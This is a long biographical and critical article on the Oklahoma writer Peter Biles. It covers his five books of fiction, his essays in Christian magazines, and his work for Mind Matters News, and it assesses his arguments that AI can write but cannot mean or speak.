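# Peter Biles: education, fiction and work for Mind Matters News

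## Education, books and magazine writing, 2019 to 2026

Peter Biles is an American fiction writer and essayist from Oklahoma. He has published five books of fiction and, since at least December 2022, has written about technology and artificial intelligence (AI) for Mind Matters News, a site of news and commentary on human and artificial intelligence. The Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, a program of the Discovery Institute, publishes the site. The institute is a conservative think tank in Seattle best known for promoting intelligent design, the claim that features of living things and the universe show that an intelligent cause made them. The scientific community rejects intelligent design as pseudoscience. In March 2023, Mind Matters News identified Biles as "Writer & Editor" at the institute's Center for Science & Culture, which promotes intelligent design.

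The institute also has programs on transportation, communications and foreign affairs. Salvo, a Christian magazine that has published Biles dozens of times, describes the institute as non-partisan. Its two centers deal with related questions. The institute announced the Walter Bradley Center in Mind Matters' *The Threat, Promise, and Limits of AI* (2018), which opens with the question of whether human beings are "unique creatures, bearing evidence of purpose in our making" or robots of meat that unguided evolution produced by chance. This is the question at issue in the intelligent-design dispute, and the article turns to the limits of machines only after raising it. *About the Center* gives the Walter Bradley Center's mission as exploring AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", the view that human beings differ in kind, and not only in degree, from animals and machines.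 The center's work on AI therefore starts from the premise that humans are unique. According to Mind Matters, Robert J. Marks, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Baylor University, directs the center and hosts its podcast, and the science journalist Denyse O'Leary edits the site's written content.

Biles received a BA in English writing from Wheaton College, an evangelical college in Illinois, in 2019. An author note at Everand, an e-book service, gives the subject of the degree, and one at Salvo gives the year. In the summer of 2019 he was an editorial intern at Plough, the magazine of a Christian community called the Bruderhof. Plough later published his work. He also holds a master of fine arts (MFA) in creative writing from Seattle Pacific University, but the year he received it is not known. Salvo, Mere Orthodoxy and The Gospel Coalition all mention the MFA without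 a date and in nearly the same words, so they probably used the same author note.

### Five books of fiction

Biles's first two books came out about three months apart, both from Resource Publications, an imprint of the Oregon publisher Wipf and Stock. *Hillbilly Hymn*, published on June 21, 2022, is a 106-page comic tale. Arnie Tuck, a chicken farmer, loses his chickens and assumes that Bigfoot took them, since people in the small community of Jimmytown blame Bigfoot for everything. Then Arnie meets Bigfoot, decides that he has misunderstood the creature, and sets off on an adventure among animals stranger than any he knew at home. The publisher counts this short book as a novel, since it describes Biles's 2024 book as his second novel.

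Biles's *Keep and Other Stories*, a 140-page collection, followed on September 27, 2022. Its range is much wider, from fantasy to realism and from comedy to what the publisher calls the grim. The publisher names Raymond Carver, Flannery O'Connor and Anton Chekhov as influences, and describes the stories' common subject as human relations in a world that values only utility and power. "Keep", the next-to-last story, is meant to pull the collection together. Its main characters are two teenage lovers in a dying lumber town in Colorado, unsure of each other and of what the world has for them.

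Biles's third book, *Through the Eye of Old Man Kyle*, "wasn't really planned," he told his newsletter readers in *A New Novel Coming This Summer*. The summer before, he had started writing daily journal entries in the voice of a veteran camp staffer, drawing on a summer camp where he had once worked. After two months he had 50,000 words and a story that had moved well away from his original idea. Wipf and Stock released the e-book on July 11, 2024.

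Hunter Saint, the narrator of Biles's *Through the Eye of Old Man Kyle* (2024), expects an ordinary last summer at Camp Woodward. He plans to lifeguard, think over his time at college and win over a girl he has loved since high school. In the publisher's summary, a withdrawn new staffer named Jordan Caol fires a gun in the recreation field and runs off into the wilderness, and Hunter goes after him. The plot borrows from the parable of the prodigal son, except that the searcher also needs to be found. The book is structured like an adventure story, and the Australian bookseller Angus & Robertson lists the e-book under crime and mystery, but Biles describes it in almost entirely religious terms.

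He took the idea from the introduction to *The Problem of Pain*, where the novelist and Christian apologist C.S. Lewis wrote about the "numinous", a sense that some presence haunts the natural world. Lewis thought religions everywhere share this sense. Biles grants that it could be an illusion. Hunter feels it and can't stop feeling it, but he doesn't know whether the thing watching him is God, death or the camp's legendary ghost, Old Man Kyle. Biles called this a "woefully inadequate stab" at a story about looking for the person behind the world, and left readers to decide whether Hunter finds anything.

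The sample chapter that came with the announcement gives a fair idea of the method. Hunter has been filling water jugs at night, with a pellet pistol on his hip because a coyote bit someone the year before. He looks up past the flame of an oil refinery at the stars, and it strikes him that if God made all of it, God is also looking at him. He feels that he is at both the center and the edge of existence, a feeling close to terror. He rushes back and tells a girl named Lorrie, who asks whether he brought pot to camp. By the time she takes him seriously, the feeling has mostly gone and he is trying to get it back. The comedy helps because Hunter's language for the experience ("like John the Baptist or something") would be hard to accept in a wholly serious scene.

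Resource Publications released *Last November*, Biles's second story collection, on April 22, 2025. Shorter lists of his work tend to omit the 196-page book. In its stories, a long-lost brother comes home to his sister; two cousins climb their childhood treehouse and time stops; the survivor of a space station explosion searches the debris for a lover; and a child prodigy gets lost on an Oregon beach. The characters want someone to tell them that they matter, in a world where, according to the publisher, the ties between people have broken. Biles intends the last two stories to be read as a pair, and the publisher says they affirm life in the end.

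No independent review of *Last November* is known. Booksellers and libraries list it with the publisher's description, and the praise for the earlier books ("hilarious", "shimmering") is also publisher's copy. These sources describe what the books are about but give little evidence of how critics or readers received them.

Biles's newest book, *What the Tree Saw: Short Fictions* (2026), is 112 pages long. It opens with a handful of conventional stories and ends with several very short, poetic ones. One piece, "Creeks", also appeared in his newsletter. It begins with two neighbors, Sean and Hannah, who as children "needed no philosophy of creeks and hills" and swam without knowing why. The library service Hoopla, which lends the e-book, lists the book's themes as attention, human connection and the natural world.

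The number of books listed in Biles's author notes depends on when the note was written. His note at Plough lists three, the latest being *Old Man Kyle*. His note at The Dispatch, a center-right online magazine, lists four, the latest being *Last November*. His newsletter profile, reproduced on Sidestack's directory page *Battle the Bard*, lists *What the Tree Saw* "and four other books." The five books are two novels and three collections, written in about four years.

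### Essays and the newsletter

Most of the magazines that have published Biles are Christian. Salvo has published a disproportionate share of his work, and its author page listed 52 of his articles by March 2026, including an essay on ChatGPT. Every author note that lists his outlets includes Plough, and most include the Catholic literary journal Dappled Things. Salvo's note also lists The Gospel Coalition and Breaking Ground, a pandemic-era project of the Christian magazine *Comment*. Outside the religious press, the notes list The Dispatch and The Washington Times, both conservative, and the author note to Biles's *Last November* adds RealClearBooks & Culture. Mere Orthodoxy, a reader-funded online Christian magazine, has published two of his short essays, "In Defense of George Banks" on October 25, 2023 and "Should Everyone Write?" on December 16, 2025.

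Biles's fullest statement of what fiction is for is *The Limits of the Think Piece*, dated September 24, 2025, which appeared in Inkwell, a literary publication of the evangelical magazine Christianity Today. He begins by admitting that he had caught himself reading essays about the craft of fiction when he could have been reading novels and stories. He doesn't want to give up the essays. Two craft books by the novelist John Gardner helped him a good deal, he writes, but reading them was a different experience from reading Gardner's novel *Nickel Mountain*, and he wants to know why.

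His answer concerns how visible the author is to the reader. An essayist stays in view, like a guide in Yosemite who explains how the valley formed and what to do when a bear charges. The title and subtitle tell readers roughly what to expect. A novelist stays out of sight, so someone reading a story is more like a camper alone at night, listening to hoots and growls with nobody there to explain them. Biles thinks that reading essays all the time can weaken the desire for this lonelier kind of reading. He thinks people should read fiction even though it may be uncomfortable.

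He then applies the argument to his own religious background. An Old Testament professor at his college once told the class that evangelicals love Paul and sometimes forget "the other 90 percent of the Bible." Biles takes this to mean that some Christians prefer Paul's letters, with their direct statements and advice, to stories that leave things open. But most of the Bible is narrative and poetry, and he considers those parts no less true or authoritative than the letters. Similarly, a critic can explain what a story means, or what she thinks it means, but the explanation doesn't give the reader the experience of reading it.

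This is thin as a claim about readers in general, because Biles offers only his own habits and one professor's aside, and he moves from "I" to "we" without much argument. The distinction seems sound for the kind of fiction he has in mind, though many novelists address the reader as openly as essayists do. He admits the irony of making the case for fiction in a think piece. The version of *The Limits of the Think Piece* that he sent to Inkwell's newsletter readers even had the subtitle "Stop just reading about fiction". He could have added that he also explains his own fiction, since subscribers got the theme of *Old Man Kyle* and the accompanying passage from Lewis before the sample chapter.

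The worry about reading also runs through his journalism for Mind Matters News. Of 18 recent articles on his author page in 2026, only eight are mainly about AI, going by the headlines and summaries. The others deal with smartphones, social media, newspapers, colleges and books. In "Longform Nonfiction in Decline?" Biles argues that people still need long books on complicated subjects. He suspects that the trouble such books are in is connected to an increasingly fleeting online news cycle, but says only that "perhaps it isn't coincidental". In a piece on falling literacy in schools, he proposes more storytelling as part of the remedy. He accepts that poverty and family breakdown hold students back, but warns against assuming that students from richer areas are therefore doing well.

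"What Qualifies as a Book Ban?" is more combative. Biles asks how anyone can call a Margaret Atwood novel banned when it has sold millions of copies and almost any bookstore has it. His complaint about loose language is reasonable, but people who talk about book bans often mean removal from school libraries, and high sales don't rule that out. Several of the other pieces respond to other writers' work. One on mental health awareness draws on a new study and a forthcoming book by Matthew Loftus, *Resisting Therapy Culture*, to argue that too much attention to mental illness can do harm.

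Biles publishes both fiction and commentary in his Substack newsletter, Battle the Bard, which he describes as notes "on faith, literature, and culture, plus some original creative work." In 2026, Reletter's directory entry for the newsletter counted 138 issues and dated its founding to four years earlier. Reletter calls it a weekly, but that averages about one issue every eleven days. Sidestack lists a paid tier at $5 a month or $50 a year, although the issues Reletter tracked were all free. Recent issues included the poems "Ceiling Staring" and "Joy at Her Dials", the story "Creeks", and a warning against binges of television and pizza. Another, "Why Am I Addicted to Notifications?", opens with Tristan Harris, who noticed while at Google that nobody working on Gmail seemed interested in how the product helped people.

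## Posts at the Discovery Institute and Mind Matters News, from 2022

By May 2026 Biles had the title of editor at Mind Matters News. The site lists him as "Editor, Mind Matters News" in the author notes under *AI Got Booed Off the Stage* (2026), a piece on that spring's commencement speeches, and *Does Mental Health Awareness Actually Help People?* (2026). The wording is identical, so this is one piece of evidence, though it comes from the publisher itself. It is unclear when he got the title or how he came to the Discovery Institute. No known staff page or announcement gives the date of his hiring, and there is no known account of it by Biles or the institute.

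### Titles, 2022 to 2026

Biles's earliest known article for Mind Matters News is *OpenAI Launches Impressive New Chatbot* (December 2022), published just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Another of his articles from the same weeks covers an exchange about intelligent design between ChatGPT and William Dembski, a senior fellow of the institute, who had shared the transcript with the site. Biles was writing about the concerns of both of the institute's centers almost from the start, but he could have written either piece as a freelancer.

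In Mind Matters' *Will ChatGPT Replace Human Writers?* (January 2023), Biles mentions the novel and the story collection he had published within the past year, and says that he "now" makes his living "in the writing and editing business." "Now" suggests a recent change, and "editing" suggests something more than selling articles, but he doesn't name an employer. In March 2023, Mind Matters' *ChatGPT and Personal Consciousness* introduced an essay of his in Salvo and gave his post as "Writer & Editor" for the Center for Science & Culture. This is probably the job he meant in January, which would mean he had joined the institute by then, but nothing confirms it.

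In July 2024, Mind Matters' *Biles Appears on AI Risk Podcast* gave him yet another title, "Mind Matters contributor", and said he often wrote on technology, AI and culture. He may still have worked for the Center for Science & Culture, since someone who worked for one center and wrote for the other's site would be a contributor to that site. But the title suggests that he was not yet one of the site's editors, because the notice was meant to promote his appearance and "editor" would have been more impressive.

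So the change of title probably came between July 2024 and May 2026. The 2026 author note mentions *Last November*, so someone wrote or revised it after that book came out in April 2025. But the site could have added the book to an older note without changing the title above it, so the mention doesn't date the appointment.

Two of Biles's author notes elsewhere don't mention the institute, but this doesn't show that he had left. The biography he supplied for a reading in Oklahoma, in Scissortail Creative Writing Festival's *2026* (2026), says that he is a PhD student in creative writing at Oklahoma State University and lists his books and magazines. Literally Stories' *Biles, Peter*, the author page at an online short-fiction magazine, also mentions the PhD and says that he writes often on "media, culture, and literature", without saying for whom. Salvo's *Peter Biles* leaves out his post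 at the institute too, yet it lists only his first two books, so it probably dates from between September 2022 and July 2024, a period that includes the month when Mind Matters named the post.

### What "editor" could mean

As of November 2025, Mind Matters' *About* page still named Denyse O'Leary as the editor of the site's written part and did not mention Biles. The simplest explanation for the discrepancy with his author note is that the site has more than one editor and Biles works with or under O'Leary. His title is "Editor", not "editor-in-chief" or "managing editor", and an About page doesn't have to list everyone who edits copy.

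He could also have taken over from O'Leary between November 2025 and May 2026, or earlier if the About page was out of date. But either explanation requires a change of editor, and no announcement of one is known.

Biles can therefore be called an editor at Mind Matters News as of May 2026. The evidence does not show that he is *the* editor, or that he was an editor there from 2022 to 2024, when the only editing post anyone named was at the other center. What he edits is also unknown. The author note describes only his weekly writing on "trending news in technology and culture".

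### How much he writes

"Weekly" slightly overstates Biles's output in 2026 and greatly understates it at the beginning. The oldest known page of his author archive, Mind Matters' *Peter Biles*, lists 20 articles from December 2022 and January 2023, or about ten a month. "Will ChatGPT Replace Human Writers?" quotes a magazine column dated January 10, and 12 more articles followed it that month. He therefore published 13 of the 20 articles in about three weeks, or more than four a week.

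The site's page numbers allow a rough estimate for the years in between. In April 2026, the twelfth page of the Mind Matters archive began with articles from about the fall of 2023. If the eleven newer pages held around 20 articles each, Biles wrote some 220 over the next two and a half years, or about seven a month. A similar calculation from the fourteenth page in January 2026 gives a total of about 280 since December 2022, which had probably reached 290 by the summer. If the archive has a fifteenth page, this total is too low.

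By then he was publishing much less often. On June 23, 2026, the newest page of his Mind Matters archive listed 18 articles. The oldest, "Tech Addiction is Reaching a Frightening New Level", appears in a copy of Mind Matters' *Technology Advancements* from November 7, 2025, and the newest was online by May 19, 2026. He was therefore publishing a little under three articles a month, about the same pace as his newsletter. Sources from these months mention his doctoral study and his title of editor. Either might explain the drop, but no source gives a reason. Editing also leaves no byline, so the drop in articles doesn't show that he was doing less for the site.

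The commencement piece was still at the top of the page on June 23, at least five weeks after it appeared. It is not known whether Biles has written for the site since then.

### Comments on other people's reports

Biles publishes four articles a week, which leaves little time for original reporting, and he doesn't claim to do much. Nearly all are short comments on something another person has written or said. Of the 20 on Mind Matters' oldest archive page, 19 name such a source in their opening lines, such as a story in Wired or the New York Post, a university study, a new book, or a YouTube conversation. The exception, "Will TikTok Handicap an Entire Generation?", begins with a friend of his who would open the app at ten or eleven at night and then find that it was four in the morning.

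Mind Matters' *New Article Compares Big Tech to “Big Tobacco” of the ’70s* (2023) is typical. Roughly a quarter of its 600 or so words are quoted from an opinion piece by Brad Wilcox and Riley Peterson in the Deseret News, a Utah newspaper. Biles first states their thesis that technology companies are harming children today as cigarette makers harmed smokers in the 1970s, and that governments are again doing little about it. He then quotes their analogy, in which the police would soon arrest a man who parked a van in the neighborhood and showed teenagers videos of drug use and pornography, yet the heads of the companies behind Instagram, TikTok and YouTube do nearly the same thing online and make billions. Biles adds that any parent would be alarmed to learn that someone was doing this to their child on purpose.

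Biles reports that depression among teenage girls has doubled in a decade, according to research by the psychologist Jean Twenge, and that teenagers who spend eight or more hours a day on screens report more depression than those who spend less. He calculates that eight hours a day is 56 hours a week, adds that other estimates run to ten hours a day, and concludes that teenagers spend more time on their phones than they spend asleep, with friends or at school. This doesn't follow, because the study he cites uses eight hours to separate heavy users of screens from everyone else, and the figure doesn't show how long a typical teenager spends on them. The study also counted screen time in general, not just time on phones.

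Wilcox and Peterson know that a correlation between screen time and depression doesn't prove that one causes the other, so they cite studies from Germany and Italy, which found that emotional problems among the young, especially young women, grew as broadband reached their communities. These studies are better evidence because the date when broadband reaches a town probably has little to do with how its teenagers felt beforehand, but they are about fast internet access in general. Wilcox and Peterson treat them as the strongest proof so far that "Big Tech" is to blame, and Biles quotes that claim without asking how evidence about broadband supports a conclusion about platforms like Instagram. He also doesn't mention any researcher who doubts the link.

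He doesn't examine the tobacco comparison either. He writes that smoking "was found to be dangerous in the 1970s", but the US Surgeon General had reported in 1964 that it causes lung cancer, and Congress had banned cigarette advertising on television and radio by 1971. A more careful history would have helped his case, since it would mean that legislators in the 1970s had already done more about cigarettes than their successors had about social media.

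The last part of the article covers remedies. Wilcox and Peterson expected little from Washington and appealed to the states. Biles reports that Louisiana had passed a law requiring pornography sites to check users' ages, and that a Utah proposal would require age checks and parents' permission and let families sue companies that broke the rules. He then adds a note to "parents, youth pastors, or teachers". He tells them to read Wilcox and Peterson, Twenge, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and the technology critic Tristan Harris, and to consider "radical steps" to keep children off Instagram and TikTok. The note is the most personal part of the article, and its mention of youth pastors suggests who he thinks is reading.

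The method had changed little by 2026. In his article on mental health awareness, Biles quotes the abstract of a paper in the *Journal of Applied Research in Memory and Cognition*, then an essay by the writer Freya India, a Daily Wire article by Matthew Loftus about the same paper, and the Amazon description of Loftus's forthcoming book. According to the abstract, awareness "may unintentionally cause harm" in three ways: campaigns can lower the bar for what counts as a disorder, make people watch their own moods too closely, and teach them to expect the worst of themselves. Mind Matters' subtitle for the article says that awareness can "harm more than help", but the quoted abstract doesn't compare the harms with the benefits.

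India's essay cites a 2024 survey in which 72% of Gen Z girls called mental health challenges an important part of their identity, against 27% of Boomer men. The two groups differ in both age and sex, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to a new therapeutic culture, and Biles doesn't point this out. He does distinguish people with real disorders from people in ordinary distress, and he quotes Loftus saying that therapy can save lives.

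Writing this quickly also leads to mistakes. In "So AI is 'Slightly Conscious' Now?", on the 2023 archive page at Mind Matters, Biles wrongly gives Blake Lemoine's first name as Jason. Lemoine is the former Google engineer who thought one of the company's chatbots was sentient.

### Subjects other than AI

Even in the weeks after ChatGPT's release, more than half of Biles's articles were about subjects other than AI. Of the 20 articles on the oldest archive page at Mind Matters, nine deal with AI, counting a report on China's exports of facial recognition. Five deal with social media and the young, including one on a study of how habitually checking social feeds may change the brain's response to reward and punishment, and one on the death of a 12-year-old in Argentina after a TikTok challenge. The other six vary in subject, but in all of them Biles is suspicious of technical fixes and distractions.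 They include articles on investors who hope to reverse aging, on *Frankenstein*, and on a book about medieval monks and their trouble concentrating. In an article on New Year's resolutions, Biles says almost all his bad habits involve technology, and he lists email, Twitter and cat videos.

Biles's 2023 articles for Mind Matters cover a wider range of subjects, including students who take notes on laptops, the *Barbie* film, and the country singer Oliver Anthony, whose honesty Biles connects with human exceptionalism. He is openly political in parts of "Don't Censor Western Books", where he asks what would happen if more conservatives spent their money on culture. "Why You Should Read More Fiction" discusses a *Psychology Today* article by the psychologist Jett Stone, who recommends novels to men partly because fiction seems to improve critical thinking. This case for fiction is more practical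 than the one Biles made two years later in Inkwell, where he wanted people to read stories even if they found it uncomfortable.

Biles's recent posts at Mind Matters are more often about education and the news business. He wrote about college closures, which he expects to continue unless enrollment recovers, and about the Washington Post's dismissal of hundreds of journalists. He has also followed some stories for years. In January 2023, in "More Bad News for the Metaverse", he reported that Microsoft was cutting its virtual-reality work as it laid off 10,000 people, and that Meta, which had laid off 11,000, was struggling to interest anyone in its virtual world. He followed up in 2026 with "Meta Retreats from the Metaverse", writing that people had never wanted the headsets as much as Mark Zuckerberg thought they would and that the company was shifting its attention to AI.

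## Biles's arguments about AI, from ChatGPT's launch to 2026

### Pieper and the purpose of language

Biles's main argument about AI is that a machine can produce writing but can't speak to anyone. He made it in "Will ChatGPT Replace Human Writers?", a January 2023 article for Mind Matters that responded to the British writer Sean Thomas. Thomas had argued in the Spectator on January 10 that writers were finished because all writing is algorithmic, and computers are good at algorithms and will get better. ChatGPT couldn't yet manage the syntax of a poet like Gerard Manley Hopkins, but Thomas thought it soon would, and he advised writers to quit.

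Biles admits that reading this put a knot in his stomach. He says little against Thomas's forecast, but he disputes the premise that writing is merely algorithmic. He relies on *Abuse of Language, Abuse of Power* by the twentieth-century philosopher Josef Pieper. According to Pieper, people use words to name something real, and they name it for someone. A speaker with no interest in reality can give fine speeches but can't take part in a dialogue. Biles adds his own premise, that AI has no interest in the truth or in the reader, and concludes that it can't do what language is for. He allows that AI might "sloppily" name things, since it can report facts, but thinks Pieper would doubt even that.

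Pieper was writing about the sophists of Plato's time, clever rhetoricians who cared more about persuasion than truth. His standard is an awkward fit for Biles's argument, because the sophists were conscious human beings and by that standard they still failed to converse. An interest in truth therefore separates honest speakers from dishonest ones, and Biles needs something else to separate people from machines.

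In *ChatGPT versus the Human Voice in Literature*, published in Salvo in March 2023, Biles writes that the chatbot "fails and will always fail to tell a story" because it isn't a person. He relies mainly on Christina Bieber Lake, a professor of English at Wheaton, his old college, who argues in *Beyond the Story* that a story requires conscious persons interacting on purpose. On this view, a computer can't intend the stories it generates because it has no first-person consciousness. Biles also quotes Robin Phillips, who points out that describing a poem with words like "witty" and "overdone" assumes a mind behind it. The essay ends with a line "often attributed to C.S. Lewis", that we read to know we are not alone. The line comes from *Shadowlands*, William Nicholson's drama about Lewis. Mind Matters reprinted the essay that August as *Literature and Personal Consciousness*.

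### What better models change

Biles makes one claim about what machines can write and another about whether anyone means anything by the text, and he doesn't always distinguish the two. Better models are relevant to the first claim. The Salvo essay quotes Robert J. Marks's *Non-Computable You*, which says that true intelligence requires recognizing humor and symbolism and sorting out ambiguities. People can test for most of these abilities by looking at the output, and models have improved a great deal at them since 2023. Biles expected the improvement, and he accepted that some entry-level writing jobs might disappear. But even a perfect imitation of Hopkins would not show that the machine meant anything by it.

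Biles writes that ChatGPT is "pulling from a preexistent database", as if it looked up passages and rearranged them. But training a language model adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model predicts text well, and the model then uses those numbers to produce new sentences. The claim that it only copies is therefore a poor reason to say it isn't conscious, though this doesn't show that it is.

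The claim that nobody is speaking also doesn't answer the question in Biles's title, because a publisher can replace a writer with a machine that means nothing if readers will buy the result. The translator Christopher Reid, whom Biles quotes from the Wall Street Journal, expected creative workers to "post-create", reworking a machine's first draft as translators already rework machine translations. Biles calls this view calmer than Thomas's but doesn't discuss it further. It is the harder case for his argument, since a writer who reworks a draft intends the finished text and is addressing someone.

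Biles also says it is "evident" to a reader that a personal consciousness made a story or poem. Two months earlier, he had reported for Mind Matters on GPTZero, an app that a Princeton student built to tell human text from AI text, and on teachers who wondered how they would detect plagiarism. Nobody would need such an app if human authorship were evident. Biles could reply that this loss is what worries him, because a reader who feels less alone after reading a machine's poem has made a mistake. I think that is the best version of his case, but he doesn't quite state it.

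*From One Author to an AI*, which Biles wrote for Mind Matters in April 2023, draws on John Steinbeck, who told the Paris Review that a lonely writer is "like a distant star sending signals." Biles grants that a system like GPT-4 could easily do the technical work Steinbeck describes, such as devising a plot and shortening time, and that people could call an AI novel creative or insightful "in a sense." In conceding this, he gives up most of what he had taken from Phillips a month earlier. But he writes that the reader would have no chance "to step into the mind of the writer." This objection is much easier to defend than the claim that AI will always fail to tell a story, although by the end of the article he again cites Marks's view that machines will never manage creativity.

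Biles's argument is weaker when he doubts that AI can name real things. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen argue that it may be able to. They draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. The philosopher Hilary Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms because he belonged to a community of speakers who used it for them. A model learns the word from text that such speakers wrote, so its word may also refer to elms.

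Biles could reply by drawing on Saul Kripke, another founder of this tradition, who thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person it came from. Biles would deny that ChatGPT intends anything, but he would have to argue for that. Pieper's remark about interest in reality isn't enough, since a liar's words refer to things too. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument doesn't affect the other half of Biles's case, because a word can refer to elms even when nobody is addressing the reader.

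### Consciousness and the soul

If a machine could be conscious, Bieber Lake's argument would no longer rule it out as an author. In the Salvo essay, Biles simply asserts that no amount of algorithmic complexity will produce consciousness. He explains more of his reasoning in *So AI is “Slightly Conscious” Now?* (Mind Matters, October 2023), but the article begins poorly.

The mistake in Blake Lemoine's first name is odd, because Biles had it right in Salvo and Marks had interviewed Lemoine on the Mind Matters podcast, in *Blake Lemoine and the LaMDA Question* (2023). Biles then says that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, claimed in a tweet "this week" that large neural networks are slightly conscious. Sutskever posted the tweet in February 2022, about 20 months earlier and before ChatGPT existed, and said only that they "may be". Biles probably mistook an old Futurism article for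 a new one.

The author note under the article lists Biles as "Managing Editor of Mind Matters" and includes only his first two books, so he was probably an editor at the site before July 2024, even though his title that month was "contributor".

Biles opens by calling it a minority view that AI could ever become "actually 'intelligent'", and gives Lemoine's belief that a Google system was sentient as an example. But intelligence is different from sentience, and a system might solve hard problems without feeling anything. Among AI researchers, the belief that AI could become conscious isn't a minority view. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers in which 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100. The survey came after Biles's article, and AI researchers aren't necessarily experts on consciousness.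 Schwitzgebel also names prominent skeptics, including the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Ned Block.

Biles treats the question as one of worldview, asking whether Sutskever sees human beings as computational or as "embodied souls." He supports the second view with a passage by Angus Menuge, a philosopher at Concordia University Wisconsin and a contributor to *Minding the Brain*, an anthology from the Discovery Institute's own press. Menuge argues that neuroscience implicitly depends on dualism, the view that the mind is more than the physical brain. He reasons that to find out which brain states go with pain, scientists need independent evidence that pain exists, which they get from introspection about what pain feels like.

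Menuge is right that they need people's reports of their own experience. It doesn't follow that pain is non-physical, because people can know about the same thing in two ways. People knew water by its look and taste long before they knew its chemistry. Even if dualism were true, Biles would still have to show that a machine couldn't have a non-physical mind. David Chalmers, a prominent critic of materialism about consciousness, thinks machines could be conscious.

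People can also doubt Sutskever without believing in souls. A commenter in an OpenAI forum thread, *Large neural networks might be "slightly conscious"*, repeated the joke that they are slightly conscious in the way a field of wheat is "slightly pasta." In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth bases his doubts on the idea that consciousness may depend on being alive. He says no definitive answer is possible yet because researchers don't agree on the minimum that consciousness requires. Biles concedes some of this uncertainty when he calls the meaning of "conscious" an ongoing question, but he still treats Marks's "never" as the sane position.

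### Superintelligence, religion and over-reliance

In two other articles from the fall of 2023, Biles discusses what AI might do to people by commenting on work by Sigal Samuel, a Vox reporter. (He calls her "he" in both.) The September article, Mind Matters' *AI as Refashioned Religion* (2023), discusses her argument that AI developers sound like priests, promising salvation if artificial general intelligence goes well and doom if it goes badly. Samuel traces this talk partly to Christian thinkers, including the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who thought humans would merge with machines and finally with God.

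Biles finds Samuel compelling but puts "religious" in quotation marks. He cites Wesley J. Smith, who argues that Christianity contradicts transhumanism, the movement that hopes to overcome human limits, including death, through technology. Smith writes that Christians look to God's mercy for eternal life, while transhumanists expect people to achieve it themselves. He describes the doctrines fairly, but Samuel's claim is about where the ideas came from, and a movement can grow out of a religion even if their doctrines conflict.

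At the end of the article, Biles suggests that the greatest threat from AI "may not be its sophistication, but our own over-reliance on it." He says the site has made this point many times, and he doesn't argue for it here. People rely more on a tool as it gets better, so the two dangers aren't really alternatives.

His other articles suggest two worries about relying on AI. The first is that the tools are bad, which better software would fix. In a 2023 piece for Mind Matters, he reported that Google's AI search had denied that any African country begins with K, and asked whether this was supposed to replace search engines. The second is that people will lose abilities they stop using. Writing about students who used ChatGPT on final exams, including one who got A's on two of them, Biles predicted that the bot would improve but wouldn't make anyone a better thinker. This second worry seems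 to me more serious, and it gets worse as the tools improve.

The October article, Mind Matters' *New Poll Says Most People Don't Want "Super AI"* (2023), reports that ordinary people don't want superintelligence, but doesn't name the pollster or give any figures. The poll came from the AI Policy Institute, a group that favors regulation, and 63% of respondents wanted rules to actively prevent superintelligent AI. Samuel mentions extinction in the passage Biles quotes, but Biles's own comments are about the motives of large technology companies. He writes that Meta knew Instagram was harming teenage girls and kept its business model because it worked. He concludes from social media's record that perhaps "we should pump the breaks a little bit."

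### The *For Humanity* appearance

In July 2024 Biles was a guest on The AI Risk Network's *For Humanity*, a podcast devoted to the danger he had passed over. It describes itself as "solely about the threat of human extinction from AGI." Its host, the former journalist John Sherman, put the chance of doom at 75% at the start of a debate that September, according to the listing *Explore every episode of the podcast For Humanity*.

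The hour-long episode appeared on YouTube. In its announcement, Mind Matters listed the subjects, among them artificial general intelligence (AGI), religion and social media, but didn't report what either man said. It also asked how people can hold on to "the perennial truths of human exceptionalism" amid the hype. This is the site's usual question, and it is quite different from Sherman's. Being a guest on the show doesn't imply agreement with the host. Sherman has also interviewed Daniel Faggella, who wants people to discuss how AGI could become humanity's "worthy successor", and the head of a company that hopes for trillions of AGI-enabled robots by 2035.

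In the 2023 articles on consciousness, superintelligence and religion, Biles doesn't argue either way about whether AI could wipe out humanity. He describes such fears as other people's, and finds it "baffling" that AI's leaders call their creations both a savior and a possible grim reaper, though a powerful technology can be both. He agrees with Marks that AI will never match human intelligence, but doesn't conclude that it couldn't wipe out humanity. That wouldn't follow, because a system could be dangerous without understanding anything in Marks's sense.

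### Articles from late 2025 and 2026

By late 2025 Biles was writing mostly about AI products and the public's reaction to them. The headlines and summaries on his Mind Matters author page don't mention extinction. In "New ChatGPT Ads Assume People Can't Think for Themselves" he returns to over-reliance, complaining that the ads treat people today as no longer intelligent enough to do things earlier generations "easily managed." The ads may do so, or they may only assume that customers are busy.

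Several of Biles's articles cover resistance to AI. He noted the criticism of Time magazine for naming AI developers its "Person of the Year", and asked whether a study of data centers' water use would set off a new kind of pushback. He reported on a Wall Street Journal article by Julie Jargon, who found teenagers less optimistic about AI than many people assume. In May 2026 he wrote about graduates booing AI at commencement, and suggested that many of them "may just want a simpler life" with work they can live on and good relationships. He words the headlines on both groups carefully. He calls teenagers "not universally excited" and writes that graduating seniors "don't all approve", which is about as much as boos at a few ceremonies could support.

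The Grok article is about a different kind of harm, in which users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, made explicit images of real people. After an outcry, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users, and had limited image creation through that account to subscribers. The harm came from people using a capable tool to hurt others rather than from relying on AI too much, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that over-reliance is a greater threat than sophistication.

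Biles also predicted that "real artistry" would help brands in 2026, and contrasted a Coca-Cola advertisement with one from Porsche that used both hand-drawn and computer-generated animation. The contrast fits his older view that what matters is whether a person is behind the work. He can't be objecting to machines as such, since computers helped make the Porsche ad.

He returned to the soul when Meta bought a social media site made up of bots, a clear example of language with nobody speaking. He wrote that AI may make people reckon with the reality of the soul, "which I also wager that no computer ..." He had been more definite in 2023, when he said "never."
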